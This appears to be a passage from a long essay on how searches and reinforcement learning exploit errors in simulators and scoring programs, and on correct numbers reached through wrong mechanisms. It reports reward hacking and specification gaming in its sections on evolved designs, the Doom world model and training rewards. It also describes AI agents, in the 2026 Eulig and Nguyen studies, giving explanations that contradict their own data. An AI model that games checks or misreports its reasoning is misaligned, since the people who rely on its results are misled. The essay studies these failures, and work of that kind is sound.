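Selection bias arises even when the list of candidates is fixed before any of them is scored. An optimiser that uses each score to choose its next candidate can make the bias worse, because it can keep moving towards inputs where the oracle's error is favourable.

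For example, a surrogate might learn from syntheses at 600 to 900 °C, where the yield rises steadily from 50% to 80%. It predicts a yield of 100% at 1,100 °C, so the optimiser recommends that temperature. But the product melts at 950 °C, and the yield is zero. The surrogate would still look almost perfect in any test on data from the original range. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which a model is accurate and calibrated on its data but the option it ranks highest achieves nothing. The optimiser goes where data are sparse, and average accuracy is a poor guide to the surrogate's accuracy there.

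Researchers who evolve designs by computer have known about such exploits for decades. In the 1990s Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake an aircraft after landing. Some applied forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and were recorded as zero, which earned a perfect score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects later cases. In a hide-and-seek game from 2020, AI players exploited a flaw in how the physics simulator handled contact by pushing a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall.

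Search can exploit real instruments too. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved physical circuits of transistors and switches to oscillate steadily at 25,000 cycles a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, using its printed tracks as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were stable enough over that time to pass.

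An optimiser can find even more errors in a learned simulator. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs. The controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the most predictable version of the simulation, it survived for about 2,090 time steps out of a maximum of 2,100. In the real game it lasted about 190, slightly less than a player moving at random.

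### Wings and drug molecules

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of a surrogate to search for aircraft wings with a high ratio of lift to drag. Each wing is a list of 38 numbers. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves equations for the airflow, takes about 30 processor-core hours per wing, while a surrogate called AeroTransformer takes about a second.

In one run, an AI agent used an optimiser to search the surrogate's predictions. From the first wing to the second, the predicted ratio rose from 32.76 to 35.70, but the CFD result rose only from 32.06 to 33.15, so more than 60% of the predicted gain was error. In another run, at lower lift, the prediction rose from 18.30 to 19.08 while the CFD result fell from 16.04 to 15.74.

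These runs do not establish how often exploitation happens, because Yang and colleagues selected them as illustrations, and in a third the surrogate stayed within 0.5% of CFD. A more systematic test used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples new designs around the best ones so far. The test made 4,096 surrogate predictions per search and sent the 32 top-ranked wings to CFD. CFD returned a score for none of these wings at low lift, only 26% at medium lift and 37% at high lift.

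The surrogate was trained only on successful CFD calculations, so it had no examples of failure. But a failed calculation does not prove that a wing is bad. Across the whole study, about two-thirds of the failures came from meshing, the step that divides the air around the wing into small cells. When Yang and colleagues tried a mesh with more layers, it worked for 605 of 1,913 wings whose calculations had failed. Some of the surrogate's apparent errors therefore came from limitations of the CFD set-up.

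Drug researchers have a similar problem with *docking*, a calculation that fits a molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores how strongly it should bind. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* found that larger molecules scored better on every protein tested, with rank correlations between size and score of up to 0.78 in absolute value. The same few large drugs topped the lists for unrelated proteins, while the established antibiotic trimethoprim ranked in the middle. An optimiser that designs molecules could exploit this bias by adding atoms.

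Rarer errors become important as searches grow. Suppose one molecule in a million is scored so wrongly that it outranks every true binder. A library of a million molecules would contain one of these artefacts, and a library of a billion would contain 1,000. A laboratory that tested the top 1,000 from the larger library would find no true binders. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports a less extreme version, in which rare artefacts dominate the list of hits as libraries grow.

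Larger searches can still be worthwhile. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library produced more potent molecules, and molecules with better docking scores were more likely to work. The comparison is uncertain because the researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, but it suggests that docking scores can be informative enough for a larger search to find better molecules.

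### When the score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes proposals, an oracle scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of proposal more common. The oracle's errors therefore change what the model proposes. Suppose 4% of a model's proposals are correct, 1% are false passes, and the oracle rejects the rest. Training that rewards all passes equally might eventually eliminate the rejected proposals. If the other two kinds stay in the same ratio, 20% of the model's proposals will then be false passes, up from 1%.

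A graded score can make an exploit take over completely. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies how common a type of proposal is by its score. If an exploit scores 1.2 and a real solution scores 1.0, an exploit that starts out 1,000 times rarer will overtake the real solution in 38 rounds. An error rate measured before training also becomes unreliable, because training changes the proposals.

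How far a model can exploit a simulator's errors depends on what the model controls. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes software that generates mechanical scenes, simulates them and turns the results into questions with known answers. Language models trained on these questions improved on problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The software chose the scenes, so the models could not seek out ones that the simulator gets wrong. They could still have learned any mistakes the simulator made consistently, though their improvement on the Olympiad problems, which came from outside the simulator, suggests that such mistakes did not dominate what they learned.

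A model that designs molecules directly controls the input to the program that scores them. In *PMO-Dock*, Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) tested Saturn, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on docking scores. For two proteins not used to tune it, 46% and 65% of the 3,000 molecules in each run were hits, meaning that they reached a docking threshold and passed tests of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The same docking program supplied both the reward and the final result, so these figures cannot distinguish molecules that would bind from molecules that score well only because of the program's errors. Simonyan and colleagues checked by hand for signs of exploitation and saw no unusual artefacts, but this is weak reassurance because a molecule can look ordinary and still have a wrong score.

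Tests on real hardware can expose the problem. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a walking robot trained in simulation on a reward written by a language model. Without random variation in the simulated physics or an instruction about safety, the real robot's speed under the resulting controller was 0.0 metres per second. The controller may have exploited a flaw in the simulator, or it may have failed to cope with ordinary differences between the simulated and real robots.

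Training on laboratory readings would avoid the simulator's errors, but it would be slow. At the dye robot's pace of five minutes per mixture, the 3,000 evaluations in one Saturn run would take more than ten days. The proposer could also exploit the instrument, as Bird and Layzell's circuit did.

### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy for a lucky error is to measure the winner again and report only the new result. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends an independent calculation of this kind. Averaging the new reading with the winning one would leave half of the lucky error in the result. Researchers can also measure every candidate several times before choosing. If the true values and the errors have equal variance, averaging four readings of each candidate raises the share of the winner's advantage that holds up on remeasurement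 from a half to four-fifths, but it takes four times as many measurements. When the winner can't be measured again, the method in Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) can adjust the winner's margin of uncertainty to allow for the selection.

None of this removes an error that recurs every time, such as one from a miscalibrated plate reader. When Yang and colleagues reran a CFD simulation of a wing on a fresh machine, it gave the same lift and drag to the last digit, so any error in the simulation would have been repeated too. Exposing a recurring error requires a *held-out oracle*, a check that makes different errors and whose results the search never receives.

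*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* shows that a second scoring method can help identify artefacts in docking results. The researchers rescored high-ranking molecules from a docking search against a bacterial enzyme, using a method that treats the surrounding water differently. They then tested 128 molecules in the laboratory. None of the 39 that the second method had marked as likely artefacts detectably inhibited the enzyme, whereas 57% of the other 89 did.

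The choice of second method matters. According to Practical Fragments (2024), a drug-discovery blog, a more computationally intensive simulation of binding caught 37 artefacts without rejecting any confirmed hit. Another water model, also slower than the original filter, caught at most 24 and rejected nine true binders. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested neural networks that predict how a protein and a molecule fit together. The networks had done well on known binders but struggled to re-rank 2,340 laboratory-tested compounds from three docking searches. A held-out oracle has to be accurate on the unusual candidates that searches select, which good results on typical candidates do not guarantee.

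A disagreement between two oracles does not show which one is wrong. One of the WingBench agents built its own set of predictive models and put off testing a family of wings partly because those models disagreed with AeroTransformer. When it tested one, CFD gave a ratio of 24.89, close to AeroTransformer's prediction of 24.85 and well above the 22.91 that the agent's own models had predicted.

A held-out oracle also becomes a weaker check with repeated use. If it is used to choose the best of 50 equally good finalists, the winner's score will err in its favour by about 2.2 standard deviations on average, so the winner needs another fresh test. If the optimiser uses the results to make new proposals, it can start to exploit the held-out oracle's errors as well. Yang and colleagues avoid this by grading each search's recommended wing without giving the optimiser any feedback from the grade.

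### Keeping the search where the oracle works

An uncertainty penalty can also steer the search away from inputs where the oracle is unreliable, by subtracting some multiple of the estimated error from each score. With a penalty of one standard deviation, a wing with a predicted ratio of 35 ± 3 scores 32 and ranks below one at 33 ± 0.5, which scores 32.5. The penalty may also count against a real breakthrough, because that too may look uncertain. Bayesian optimisation often does the reverse and seeks out uncertain candidates to learn from them. A laboratory may therefore want to explore uncertain designs but apply a penalty when it picks the final one.

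The agent that found the overrated wing at 35.70 tried penalizing candidates by 5.083 points for each unit of distance from the nearest wing in the surrogate's source data. The next CFD result rose from 33.15 to 33.40, and the one after that was no better. The agent had estimated the size of the penalty from only two wings, so the small improvement is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

Estimates of reliability can also fail on the designs that a search proposes. Yang and colleagues trained three programs to predict which wings would fail in CFD. On the source data, the programs ranked a randomly chosen wing that failed as riskier than a randomly chosen wing that succeeded 65% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On wings that optimisers had proposed, the figure ranged from 41% to 75%, depending on the program and the lift.

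Adding randomness to a simulator can make its errors harder to exploit. When Ha and Schmidhuber made their simulation of Doom less predictable, the controller's survival time in the simulation fell to about 920 steps, but its survival time in the real game rose from 190 to about 1,090. Adding even more randomness reduced survival time in the real game.

Some searches can use results from the slower oracle to change what they propose next. Yang and colleagues tested a version of CMA-ES that did this by running CFD at intervals. At medium and high lift, 77% of its CFD tests returned a score, compared with 27% and 35% when the algorithm could use the results only to choose among wings it had already generated. The best wings found with feedback were slightly worse on average, at 33.04 against 33.22 for medium lift, but every search found a usable wing instead of four in ten. Each search needed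 32 CFD tests, or roughly 1,000 core hours at the average compute per test. At low lift, only 4% of the tests returned a score even with this feedback.

A hard limit on the search region takes less computation. WingBench keeps each of the 38 numbers that describe a wing within 3.5 standard deviations of its average. Measured in standard deviations, a typical wing in the source data is about √38, or 6.2, from the average wing, while a corner of the permitted region is 3.5√38, or 21.6, away. An optimiser can therefore stay within every limit and still reach combinations unlike anything in the data. Tighter limits would exclude more of these combinations, including any that are good wings.

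Limits can also rule out an exploit once someone has noticed it. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a dangerous mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers removed those coils from its options and retrained it successfully. In the hide-and-seek game, the designers added walls because the hiders had learned to escape by running away forever, and the ramp that later disappeared went through one of those walls.

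## How a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism

A proposal can earn a correct score even when its explanation is false, because several mechanisms can produce the same output. A check of the output alone passes all of them, however accurate the measurement. If two mechanisms predict an absorbance of 0.80 and a third predicts 0.65, a plate reader measurement of 0.80 counts against the third but leaves the odds between the first two unchanged.

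Philosophers of science call this the *underdetermination* of theory by evidence. It concerns what to credit when a prediction succeeds, unlike the Duhem–Quine problem, which is about what to blame when one fails. Rival theories are easy to construct on paper. Any formula that fits measurements at c = 0.5, 1 and 2 will fit them just as well if a multiple of (c − 0.5)(c − 1)(c − 2) is added to it. A common reply is that no scientist would take such a formula seriously. The more practical worry is a sensible rival that nobody has thought of yet, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls an unconceived alternative.

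### Two rate laws

Suppose a chemist measures how the rate r of a reaction depends on the concentration c of an ingredient, in units where r = 1 when c = 1. Two candidate laws are

r = 2c / (1 + c)  and  r = √c

The first describes a catalyst with a limited number of sites. When the ingredient is scarce, the rate is proportional to c, but the rate levels off at 2 as the sites fill up. The second could arise if a few of the molecules split in half and the halves do the reacting, because the concentration of halves is then proportional to the square root of c.

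Both laws give a rate of 1 at c = 1. Chemists also look at the logarithmic slope, roughly the percentage change in the rate when the concentration rises by 1%. The slope is 1/(1 + c) for the first law, or 0.5 at c = 1, and 0.5 everywhere for the second. Small changes in concentration around c = 1 will therefore not distinguish the two laws either.

| c | 2c / (1 + c) | √c | Excess of the second over the first |
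|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | none |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.414 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 74% |

If the error in each rate has a standard deviation of 0.07, a reading at c = 2 that falls exactly on one law's prediction favours that law over the other by only about 2 to 1. A reading from the same instrument at c = 10 would easily distinguish them. A chemist who has worked only between c = 0.5 and c = 2 and trusts the square-root law might build a reactor to run at c = 10 and get little more than half the expected output.

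Even a perfect curve would not identify the mechanism. The Michaelis–Menten equation for enzymes has the same form as the first law, so an enzyme dissolved in water and a solid catalyst with a limited number of sites can give identical rates at every concentration.

### A constant that absorbs a missing effect

Wrong mechanisms can produce right numbers in several ways. In the simplest, someone tunes a constant until it makes up for an effect the theory leaves out, as the fitted efficiency did for friction in O'Hagan's imaginary machine. Isaac Newton did something similar with the speed of sound. His theory gave 979 feet per second, but the measured speed was 1,142. In the second edition of his *Principia*, in 1713, he closed the gap with two assumptions. He supposed that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly and that these take up about a tenth of its path, which brought the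 figure to 1,088. He also supposed that one part in eleven of the air is vapour that does not take part in the vibration, which added another 5% and brought the figure to 1,142.

Newton had missed the effect of heating. A sound wave squeezes air too quickly for the heat to escape, and the warmed air springs back harder. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked this out in 1816. The heating raises the speed of sound by a factor of √1.4, or about 18%, and Newton's two assumptions had together raised his calculated speed by 17%.

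Newton's explanation fails when the air is dry or is replaced by another gas. It implies that sound travels about 5% more slowly in perfectly dry air, but at room temperature humidity changes the speed by less than 1%. In argon, heating from compression raises the speed by 29%, so a 17% correction would leave the prediction about 10% too low.

### Errors that cancel

In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained why some lines in the spectrum of hydrogen are split into closely spaced pairs. He assumed that the electron orbits the nucleus in an ellipse, like a planet, and moves fast enough for relativity to matter. His formula correctly predicts that the second energy level is split by 45 millionths of an electronvolt. In 1928 Paul Dirac's quantum theory of the electron gave the same set of energies.

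Yet Sommerfeld's mechanism was wrong in at least two ways. Electrons behave as waves and do not follow orbits, and they have a property called spin, which nobody had yet proposed. The two errors happen to cancel in hydrogen. Correcting only the first makes the answer worse, because a relativistic wave equation without spin gives a splitting of 121 millionths of an electronvolt, almost three times too large. Erwin Schrödinger found this disagreement in 1925 and put his relativistic equation aside. The theory of orbits also failed for helium, which has only one more electron than hydrogen.

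An automated search that accepts a change only if it improves the fit could get stuck in the same place. It would reject the wave equation because it made the prediction worse, even though the wave equation was half of the correct answer.

### A proxy that stops tracking the cause

A proxy is something researchers measure in place of what they care about. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The researchers confirmed that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned about 1,500 patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

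The doctors had counted the extra beats correctly, and the link with sudden death was real. In untreated patients, extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs removed the sign without repairing the damage, and they could trigger fatal rhythms of their own. A proxy that predicts an outcome well when people only observe it may therefore stop doing so once they intervene to change it.

### Ammonia from the wrong source

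A signal can also be real but come from a different source. A well-documented recent case is the search for a new way to make ammonia, the raw material of most fertiliser. Factories combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at 350 to 450 °C and 150 to 200 times atmospheric pressure. Many chemists would like to make ammonia from nitrogen gas and water at room temperature, using electricity. In a typical experiment, they bubble nitrogen through a water-based solution, apply a voltage to a catalyst for a few hours, and measure the ammonia in the liquid. Since 2010 they have reported success with many different catalysts, which is odd because nitrogen gas is very unreactive.

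*Electrochemical ammonia synthesis* is one group's account of failing for years to repeat these results. With great care, the researchers could get the background ammonia in their apparatus down to 10 parts per billion, the least that their chemical test could detect. When they were less careful, they found up to 300 parts per billion, which at first looked like success. The measurements were correct, but the ammonia came from the chemicals, the gas supply and the researchers' nitrile gloves, among other sources, and not from the catalyst.

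Nitrogen oxides and related compounds such as nitrate are harder to catch. A cell can turn them into ammonia much more easily than it can nitrogen gas. They don't show up in a test for ammonia before the experiment, and the ammonia appears only when the voltage is on, just as it would if the catalyst worked. In *Identification and elimination of false positives in electrochemical nitrogen reduction studies*, Choi, Suryanto and colleagues (2020) calculated that a flow of 100 millilitres a minute of 99.999% pure nitrogen could produce 0.68 nanomoles of ammonia a second if the other gases in it, which may make up 10 parts per million, were all nitrogen oxides. They regard any rate below 0.1 nanomoles a second per square centimetre of electrode as too low to be convincing.

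Choi and colleagues also tested bismuth and gold, two of the most successful catalysts in the literature. With contamination under control, neither made a measurable amount of ammonia from nitrogen. When the researchers added nitrogen oxides, both made ammonia at 0.1 to 1 nanomoles per second per square centimetre. Carbon catalysts containing nitrogen made ammonia even in argon, probably because they were breaking down. Once this ammonia production had died away, switching from argon to nitrogen produced no measurable ammonia. Choi and colleagues think contamination probably explains the original reports, but they don't claim to have proved it.

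In 2019 the group that had spent years on failed replications published a protocol to separate real results from false ones. Its central control is to run the cell on nitrogen-15 gas, whose atoms have one more neutron than ordinary nitrogen-14. Any ammonia the cell makes from the gas will contain nitrogen-15, while ammonia from gloves or breath will contain very little, because nitrogen-15 makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. Choi and colleagues built on this and other protocols, adding a test with a small, fixed volume of gas.

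| Experiment | Result if the ammonia comes from nitrogen gas | Contamination it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Argon, voltage on | No ammonia | Nitrogen compounds in the solution, catalyst or equipment |
| Nitrogen, voltage off | No ammonia | Ammonia that arrives with the gas |
| Small fixed volume of nitrogen, voltage on | Production continues | Nitrogen oxides in the gas, which soon run out |
| Nitrogen-15, voltage on | As much ammonia as with ordinary nitrogen, but labelled | Unlabelled nitrogen from any source |

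No single row is enough. The argon test, for example, misses impurities in the nitrogen because it replaces the cylinder they come from.

The nitrogen-15 test has the same weakness if the labelled gas is impure. De Ras, Hollevoet and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond acceptable limits*, found 73 parts per million of labelled ammonia in a commercial supply. After four hours, their bismuth cell contained 0.68 micromoles of ammonia when run on ordinary nitrogen and 8.6 when run on nitrogen-15. At their flow rate of 20 millilitres a minute, the labelled gas would have carried in about 14 micromoles of ammonia over that time, more than enough to explain the result. A chemist who looked only for labelled ammonia would have concluded that the catalyst was converting nitrogen. A catalyst that really did so would make about the same amount of ammonia from either gas, so the 2019 protocol requires the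 two amounts to match.

Few papers had met such standards. Choi and colleagues graded 127 studies of water-based cells on whether the rate was high enough, whether the nitrogen-15 tests were reliable, and whether the researchers had measured nitrogen oxides. None fully met all three criteria. Only one met two, and a later retest by the same team suggested that its catalyst didn't work. None of the 127 claims is therefore well supported, though some may still be true.

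Many of the papers had also used density functional theory calculations as evidence that the reaction was feasible on their catalyst. Choi and colleagues cite 16 whose calculations considered only the steps that a voltage can drive and ignored barriers of a few electronvolts in other steps. Leaving out the hardest steps can make a reaction look feasible when it is not, so the simulations appeared to confirm the measurements without being a reliable check on them.

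The 2019 protocol also needed a reaction that could pass its tests, to show that they did not reject everything. An old procedure that deposits lithium metal on an electrode in an organic solvent did pass. It made more than 1,000 parts per billion of ammonia, well above the contamination from a careless experiment, and separate laboratories reproduced it. *Optimization of Lithium‐Mediated Nitrogen Reduction via Electrolyte Engineering* describes this as the only reproducible electrochemical route from nitrogen to ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure. But *Debunking Pitfalls of Li–N2 Cells for Ammonia Electroproduction* (Mangini, Garbujo and colleagues, 2025) warns that cells built like lithium batteries may still give false positives.

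Even for the lithium route, knowing where the nitrogen comes from doesn't establish the whole mechanism. According to *The Effect of Applied Potential on the Li-mediated Nitrogen Reduction Reaction Performance*, chemists agree that lithium metal splits the nitrogen molecule to form lithium nitride, but they dispute how the nitride picks up hydrogen.

### LK-99 and copper sulfide

In July 2023 researchers in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a lead phosphate crystal containing some copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor conducts electricity with no resistance, and every known one needs intense cold or enormous pressure. Their evidence included a sharp drop in resistivity as the sample cooled through about 104 °C.

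Nature's *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023) explains that the recipe yields 17 parts of copper and 5 parts of sulfur for every part of LK-99, and that some of this forms copper sulfide as a by-product. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised 104 °C as the temperature at which copper sulfide changes its structure. He attributes the signal to the copper sulfide's superionicity, a state in which ions move easily through a solid.

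Other groups tested the idea. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) reports that the resistivity of copper sulfide alone drops by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at its structural change. The temperature of the drop differed by 13 degrees between cooling and warming, which is typical of a change in crystal structure but not of a superconductor without a magnetic field.

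The impurity could therefore produce the signal by itself. Testing whether LK-99 could also produce it required samples without copper sulfide. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reports that the jump in resistivity disappeared after the sulfide was washed out of a sample. Washing might also have altered the LK-99, but *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reports the same outcome for a sample without the impurity. That sample was an insulator, with a resistivity above 100 billion ohm-centimetres, and showed none of the claimed anomalies.

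An automated search could easily make this kind of mistake worse, although neither the ammonia case nor LK-99 involved AI. Suppose a self-driving laboratory is set up to maximise ammonia and can adjust the nitrogen flow. Raising the flow from 20 to 100 millilitres a minute delivers five times as much nitrogen oxide. The ammonia reading may well go up, and the optimiser will then favour faster flows.

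### When a good prediction is enough

Someone who only needs a number may not care why it is right. Harbour authorities have long predicted tides by adding up regular oscillations, with periods known from astronomy and sizes fitted to past water levels at the same harbour. They can do this without a theory of how water moves around the coast. Similarly, a chemist who always runs a reactor between c = 0.5 and 2, and can tolerate a 6% error, can use either rate law.

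*Position* (Eulig, 2026), a paper on AI agents in physics, criticises judging AI scientists by results alone but accepts this defence for many applications. Checking a mechanism takes a lot of work, and testing predictions on fresh data is often sufficient if the model will be used under the same conditions as the test. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) goes further and argues that in protein structure prediction and materials discovery there is no gap between right numbers and right physics, because the numbers are the goal. This is more convincing for proteins, where predictions are compared with measured structures. Searches for materials often compare predictions with DFT energies, and the A-Lab's disordered products show that even an accurate energy for an ordered crystal may not predict what a furnace will produce.

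The defence depends on conditions staying the same, and researchers may not know which conditions matter. A model trained on one laboratory's ammonia readings might predict the next hundred correctly and then fail when somebody changes the gas cylinder. If nobody recorded the purity of the gas, the model's inputs could all still be within the tested range. Dredging a harbour can likewise make its tide predictions inaccurate, although the Moon and Sun move as before.

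Prediction alone is also a poor guide to what will happen when people act on it, as the heart patients' doctors discovered. Some claims are useful only if the mechanism is right. The ammonia experiments were valuable only if the nitrogen came from the gas, because traces of ammonia from laboratory gloves are no use for making fertiliser in a factory. Eulig argues that scientific claims in general extend beyond the conditions that produced them, to conditions where there are no data yet to test them.

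## Two studies of AI agents that passed tests for the wrong reasons

People came up with the wrong explanations for the ammonia and LK-99 results. In 2026 two physicists documented similar mistakes by AI agents, in settings where anyone can recompute the agents' numbers. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to find a way to tell two kinds of particle apart in a simulation. Nguyen supervised an agent that wrote cosmology software and tested it against an established program.

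### Muons and electrons in ice

Some neutrino detectors are arrays of light sensors frozen into glacial ice. A neutrino that strikes an atom can produce a fast electron or a fast muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Both give off Cherenkov light, which a charged particle emits when it moves through a material faster than light does. Eulig simulated muons and electrons passing a single sensor at distances of 10 to 25 metres, using Geant4, a standard program for modelling particles in matter. The agents had to determine whether the photons' arrival times could show which particle had passed.

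A muon flies through the ice in a straight line and emits light at about 42° to its path. Only a short stretch of the track is in the right place to aim light straight at the sensor, and those photons arrive first, within a few nanoseconds (ns) of each other. Light from the rest of the track arrives later, after scattering in the ice or by way of electrons that the muon knocks loose. An electron instead sets off a cascade of other particles a few metres long, whose light arrives over about 10 ns. The muon's light should therefore have the sharper start, which Eulig measures with the early fraction:

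f(W) = (photons that arrive less than W after the first) / (all photons in the event)

With W set to 1 ns, this fraction is about twice as large for muons as for electrons at 10 and 20 metres. At 25 metres, only about four photons per event reach the sensor, too few for a run of 50 events to show a difference.

The standard deviation of the arrival times in an event, σ, is an alternative measure with two weaknesses. It is 2 to 4 ns larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres but nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres. It is also sensitive to a few late photons. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the muons' average σ at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 ns, while the early fraction hardly changed.

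### The four prompts and the coding rule

Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and four each with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each, an agent ran the simulator and wrote its own analysis code and final report without human help. The episodes used four prompts that gave different amounts of guidance.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude agents that chose a sound timing measure (of 5) | Claude agents with a wrong mechanism (of 5) | Gemini agents with a wrong mechanism (of 2) |
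|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The open question | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | The question and five required steps, including a list of what could be wrong | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Instructions to compare σ with the early fraction, and a false claim that electrons produce more early light | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An episode counted as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if it met two conditions. First, the agent's method had to reproduce the claimed result when Eulig reran it on the agent's data, at the distances the agent had offered as evidence. Second, the agent's explanation had to contradict those data, or the agent had to present it as general based on only one or two distances. Seven episodes met both conditions, four of the 20 with Claude and three of the eight with Gemini.

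An eighth episode failed the first condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that its measure separated the particles almost completely at 10 metres. In the agent's own data, the measure ranked a randomly chosen muon event above a randomly chosen electron event only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The zero for Claude under prompt B is less impressive because four of the five agents gave no mechanism for their final choice, so they could not give a wrong one. Three of those four just counted photons, which works at short range because electrons produce more light. Outside prompt C, agents explained their choice in 14 episodes, and Eulig found fault with eight of the explanations, including the one in the failed Gemini episode.

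### The relative window

The three Claude agents that went wrong under prompt A independently made the same mistake. They led with other measures, but each also calculated the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of an event's own time range, from its first photon to its last. At 10 metres this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons' compact cascades give them the sharper burst of early light. When Eulig applied the fixed 1 ns window to the same events, the order reversed, and the share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

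The relative window gave a misleading answer because electron events had more photons than muon events, typically 114 versus 14. An event with more photons is more likely to have one that arrives very late. A single late photon stretches the time range, so the first quarter of that range is longer and includes more of the other photons.

This effect can produce a large gap by itself. If photon delays followed the same exponential distribution for both particles, the first quarter of the range would hold on average about 72% of the photons in a 114-photon event and 55% in a 14-photon event. The gap should then disappear when the counts are equal. At 25 metres both particles produce about four photons, and in the agents' own data both averages were 0.51. In a larger sample pooled from other episodes, muons averaged slightly higher at that distance, with 0.53 against 0.48.

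The fraction of photons in the fixed window also depends slightly on the photon count, because the first photon always falls inside the window. In a 14-photon event, that photon contributes 0.07 to the fraction. Without it, the fractions for typical events would be about 0.32 for muons and 0.16 for electrons, so the photon count cannot explain why muons have the higher fraction.

The three agents reported that their signal faded with distance. They correctly identified where the measure worked but gave the wrong explanation for it.

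### Finding the measure and using it

None of the five Claude agents given the open question (prompt A) chose the early fraction with a fixed window. All five agents given its formula (prompt C) calculated it correctly, settled on a window of 0.5 or 1 ns, and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres. If the two prompts were equally helpful, a split this extreme in that direction would have a 1 in 252 chance of occurring. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but prompt C also explained the physics and suggested which particle would have more early light. Prompt C tested whether agents could carry out an analysis that prompt A left them to think of themselves.

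The results for prompt B fall in between. All five Claude agents calculated some version of the early fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 ns or more. These windows include so much of the later light that the measure ranked a random pair of events correctly only 55% to 66% of the time, and the agents dropped it. Two of the five had correctly explained that electrons knocked loose by the muon produce late light, but neither chose the narrow window that this explanation implies.

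Episode 19 used prompt D, which included the false claim that electrons produce more early light. The agent tested and rejected the claim, as did the other four Claude agents given this prompt. It then chose σ as the best measure and explained that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 ns. In its own results for 10 metres, σ was 6.73 ns for muons and 6.52 ns for electrons.

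The agent also dismissed the early fraction as unreliable, although its own table showed a higher early fraction for muons at all three distances (0.365 against 0.170, 0.365 against 0.200 and 0.363 against 0.338). It would have earned a perfect score on a test of whether an agent resists a false hint, even though it failed to check its own claim against the data as it had checked somebody else's.

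Under prompt B, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that muon light is more spread out and classified events above 3.79 ns as muons. At 10 metres, its own averages were 4.27 ns for muons and 5.98 ns for electrons, so the threshold favoured electrons. The case of Gemini 2.5 Flash under prompt D is weaker. Its rule that σ is larger for muons failed in its own run at 25 metres, but the rule holds at that distance in the pooled data, so the failure was a chance fluctuation. Eulig counts the case because the agent saw the reversal and still called σ robust, though a stricter coder might have left it out.

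### The coefficient of 0.27

Nguyen's agent used Claude Sonnet and Opus models to write CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent worked for 57 sessions over 12 days. CLAX-PT's results had to match nine power spectra from an older program, CLASS-PT, which served as the oracle. Power spectra describe how strongly matter or galaxies cluster at each length scale.

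Two effects made the task difficult. First, sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, which appears as ripples in the power spectrum. Large-scale motions have since blurred the ripples, so the program has to damp them. Second, astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from Earth, so clustering looks different along the line of sight. Six of the nine spectra, called multipoles, describe this dependence on direction.

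After 24 sessions, the three spectra that ignore direction were within 1% of CLASS-PT. The multipoles were off by between 8% and 86%, and the agent spent the next 33 sessions trying to fix them. Its code relied on fixed coefficients, worked out in advance, to turn the calculation into each multipole. This works only if the damping is the same in every direction, but the motions that blur the ripples also distort the measured distances. The damping depends on

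Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] σᵥ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) σ²(BAO)

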